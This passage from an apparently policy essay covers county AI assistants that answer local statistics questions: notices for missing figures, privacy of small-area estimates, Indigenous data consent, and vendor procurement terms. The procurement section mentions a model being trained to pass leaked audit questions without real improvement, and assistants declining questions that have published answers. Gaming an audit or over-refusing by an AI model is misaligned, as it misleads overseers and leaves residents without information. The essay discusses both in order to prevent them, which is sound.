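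> We have no disability figure for your community, and we have not found one published anywhere. We last checked in November 2026. This does not mean that disability is rare there. You do not need this figure to apply for disability services. We can show you the county's rate, but it describes a different population. If you know of a local count, please tell us at the address below.

The second notice gives residents more help than a bare "I don't know," which would leave the group worse served than everyone else. A resident seeking help for a relative may find the sentence about applying for services more useful than any percentage. A resident writing a grant application can cite the county's dated statement that no figure exists. Both would still get poorer service than a resident of Ohio's capital, and only new data can fix that. The county should count how often it sends this notice for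 each topic and use the totals to decide what to survey next.

Some agencies will prefer to put the same warning under every answer, saying that AI can make mistakes. Readers cannot use this warning to tell which figures are unreliable. Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 figures a month and 30 are unreliable. An answer with the general warning has a 3% chance of being unreliable. If the assistant instead shows a specific notice on 27 of the unreliable answers and mistakenly on 20 reliable ones, an answer with a notice has a 57% chance of being unreliable (27 of 47).

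People also learn to ignore frequent warnings. In a 2006 review of computer systems for prescribing drugs, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. A resident who asks one question a year sees far fewer warnings than a doctor who gets dozens of alerts a day, but the lesson for design is probably the same. Every survey figure should come with its range, and the longer notice should appear only when the figure is too imprecise for common uses. The agency can define "too imprecise" with the thresholds that statisticians already use for withholding figures.

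Ordinary software should insert these notices from the codes attached to the data, so that the model cannot omit or soften them. The answers in Webb's earlier run scored 1.55 out of 2 for communicating uncertainty, even with expert notes. People can also translate the notices properly into the languages residents use, because the notices follow a few fixed patterns. This approach works only when the software recognises which group and topic the resident means, so the assistant should ask when it doesn't.

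### In the public record

The public record should list the assistant's data sources and the date of each, the groups and topics for which it has no reliable figure, and the audit results for each kind of group, with the number of test questions. *Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI — Carefully* (Gerard, 2026) reports that Lynda Laughlin of the Census Bureau, speaking at a 2026 event about models that classify survey answers, said agencies need to know where errors concentrate. An average accuracy figure would hide those concentrations from both agencies and the public.

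The record also needs a review date, because the gaps change. *Counted* (Hardy, 2026) describes changes that OMB was reviewing in October for the 2030 census, including a citizenship question and a rollback of the standards for collecting data on race and ethnicity. If the census drops a category, a group that has a figure today may have none after 2030, and a record written in 2026 would then refer to a table that no longer exists.

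Publishing detailed data on small groups can threaten privacy, even when the data concern the assistant and not the people. If the county reports that residents of a village of 400 asked three questions about HIV, neighbours may start guessing who asked. The county should combine such counts across communities or publish them only in broad bands. Audit results are safer because the auditor writes the questions, but publishing a failed answer as an example could still repeat a sensitive figure.

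The figures themselves are harder to disclose, because a more precise estimate can reveal more about the people whose data it uses. Das and Drechsler (2026), in *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation*, measure this risk for the Fay–Herriot model of small-area estimation. The model produces a bell curve of plausible values. Das and Drechsler show that if the agency publishes a random value from this curve instead of its centre, the randomness limits what anyone can learn about a single respondent. The proof treats the model's variances as fixed.

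In the earlier example, 25 adults answered the survey, the community's own data had a weight of 0.097, and the curve had a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points. If all 25 counted equally, one person changing their answer would move the direct estimate by 4 points and the centre of the curve by:

0.097 × 4 = 0.4 points

A shift of 0.4 points is hard to detect behind random variation of 2.9. But if one respondent represented so many people that they carried a quarter of the survey weight, the same model weight would let their answer move the centre by 0.097 × 25, or 2.4 points, making it much easier to infer. Das and Drechsler also found that uneven weights affected privacy far more than sample size did in data on poverty and smoking. A rule that only sets a minimum number of respondents would not account for uneven weights.

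This protection makes the published value less accurate because it adds random variation to the model's own error. The typical error rises from 2.9 points to about 4 (2.9 × √2). An AI assistant could also undo the protection by drawing a new random value each time somebody asked. A person could then ask 100 times and average the answers, which would cut the random variation to 0.3 points, less than the 0.4-point effect of one respondent. To prevent this, the agency has to draw the value once and store it. In the United States, the agency would also need legal advice, because it is unclear whether the Commerce Department's ban on random noise in Census Bureau statistics covers a random draw from a model.

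### When a community chooses not to be counted

Some figures are missing because a community chose not to be counted. Statistics Canada listed 63 reserves and settlements as incompletely enumerated in the 2021 census. Some communities had refused permission or stopped the count, while in others the pandemic or a natural disaster had prevented it. An assistant that filled these gaps with estimates could override a decision that a community had the right to make.

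The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, set out what Indigenous peoples can expect from those who hold data about them. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. CARE responds to the open-data movement, whose principles aim to make data easy to find and reuse but pay little attention to who benefits. An accurate health figure could satisfy the open-data principles and still breach CARE, for instance if an insurer used it to raise premiums.

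These principles conflict with full disclosure in two ways. Outsiders can use a public list of gaps to learn which communities are hard to study, which may lead researchers or companies to study them without asking. A community's leaders may also want to withhold a figure that some members need, perhaps to show that their clinic is underfunded, and no general rule settles whose wishes should prevail.

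A workable compromise is to treat published and new figures differently. If a national agency has already published a figure, anyone can find it, so the assistant should give it with its range unless the county and the community have agreed otherwise. If no figure exists, the county should get the community's agreement before estimating one with a statistical model or a language model. The list of gaps should name a community only with its consent, and can otherwise give the number of communities left out. If the community approves the wording, the assistant would then tell residents that "the community keeps its own health data" and give the tribal office's contact details.

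A tribal government can give or refuse such consent, but no body has the authority to do so for Somali speakers in a county or transgender residents of a town. For these groups, the county can consult several organisations and publish only broad results, but it should not claim that the group has agreed.

### In the procurement file

Much of the information the county should disclose has to come from the vendor, and the county can get it most easily before signing the contract. M-26-04 is a useful model even for buyers it does not bind. It requires federal agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may also ask what built-in instructions the assistant has for responding when reliable information is incomplete, and how its scores differ between ambiguous and straightforward questions.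 The memorandum notes that comparisons across languages will sometimes be necessary.

A county should turn these optional requests into conditions. The vendor should report how often the assistant declines questions that have a published answer and how often it declines questions that don't, with separate figures for large and small groups. If the vendor has no such results, the county should note that in the file and run the tests itself. Vendors cannot test every community in every county, but they can test a sample of small communities and let the county add its own.

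Many counties will buy through a reseller that knows little about the model. OMB acknowledges that resellers often have less information than developers. The contract with such a reseller should at least guarantee the county's right to question the assistant freely, keep its answers and publish the results. M-25-21 tells agencies without access to a model's code or data to test it by querying it and observing the outputs.

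The county can publish the method, the number of questions and the results, but the test questions and the names of invented communities should stay secret. If they leak, a vendor could train its model to decline exactly those questions and pass the next audit without having improved. An outside auditor and the community representatives who helped write the questions should still be able to see them.

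The contract should also require the vendor to warn the county before replacing the model, changing its instructions or connecting a new search tool. Any of these can change how the assistant handles missing figures, so the county should repeat at least the questions about small communities before the change reaches residents. M-26-04 advises federal agencies to make such requirements material to payment, so that they can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a failure. A county could do the same for invented figures if the contract defines what counts as an invented figure and limits how many the vendor may leave uncorrected.
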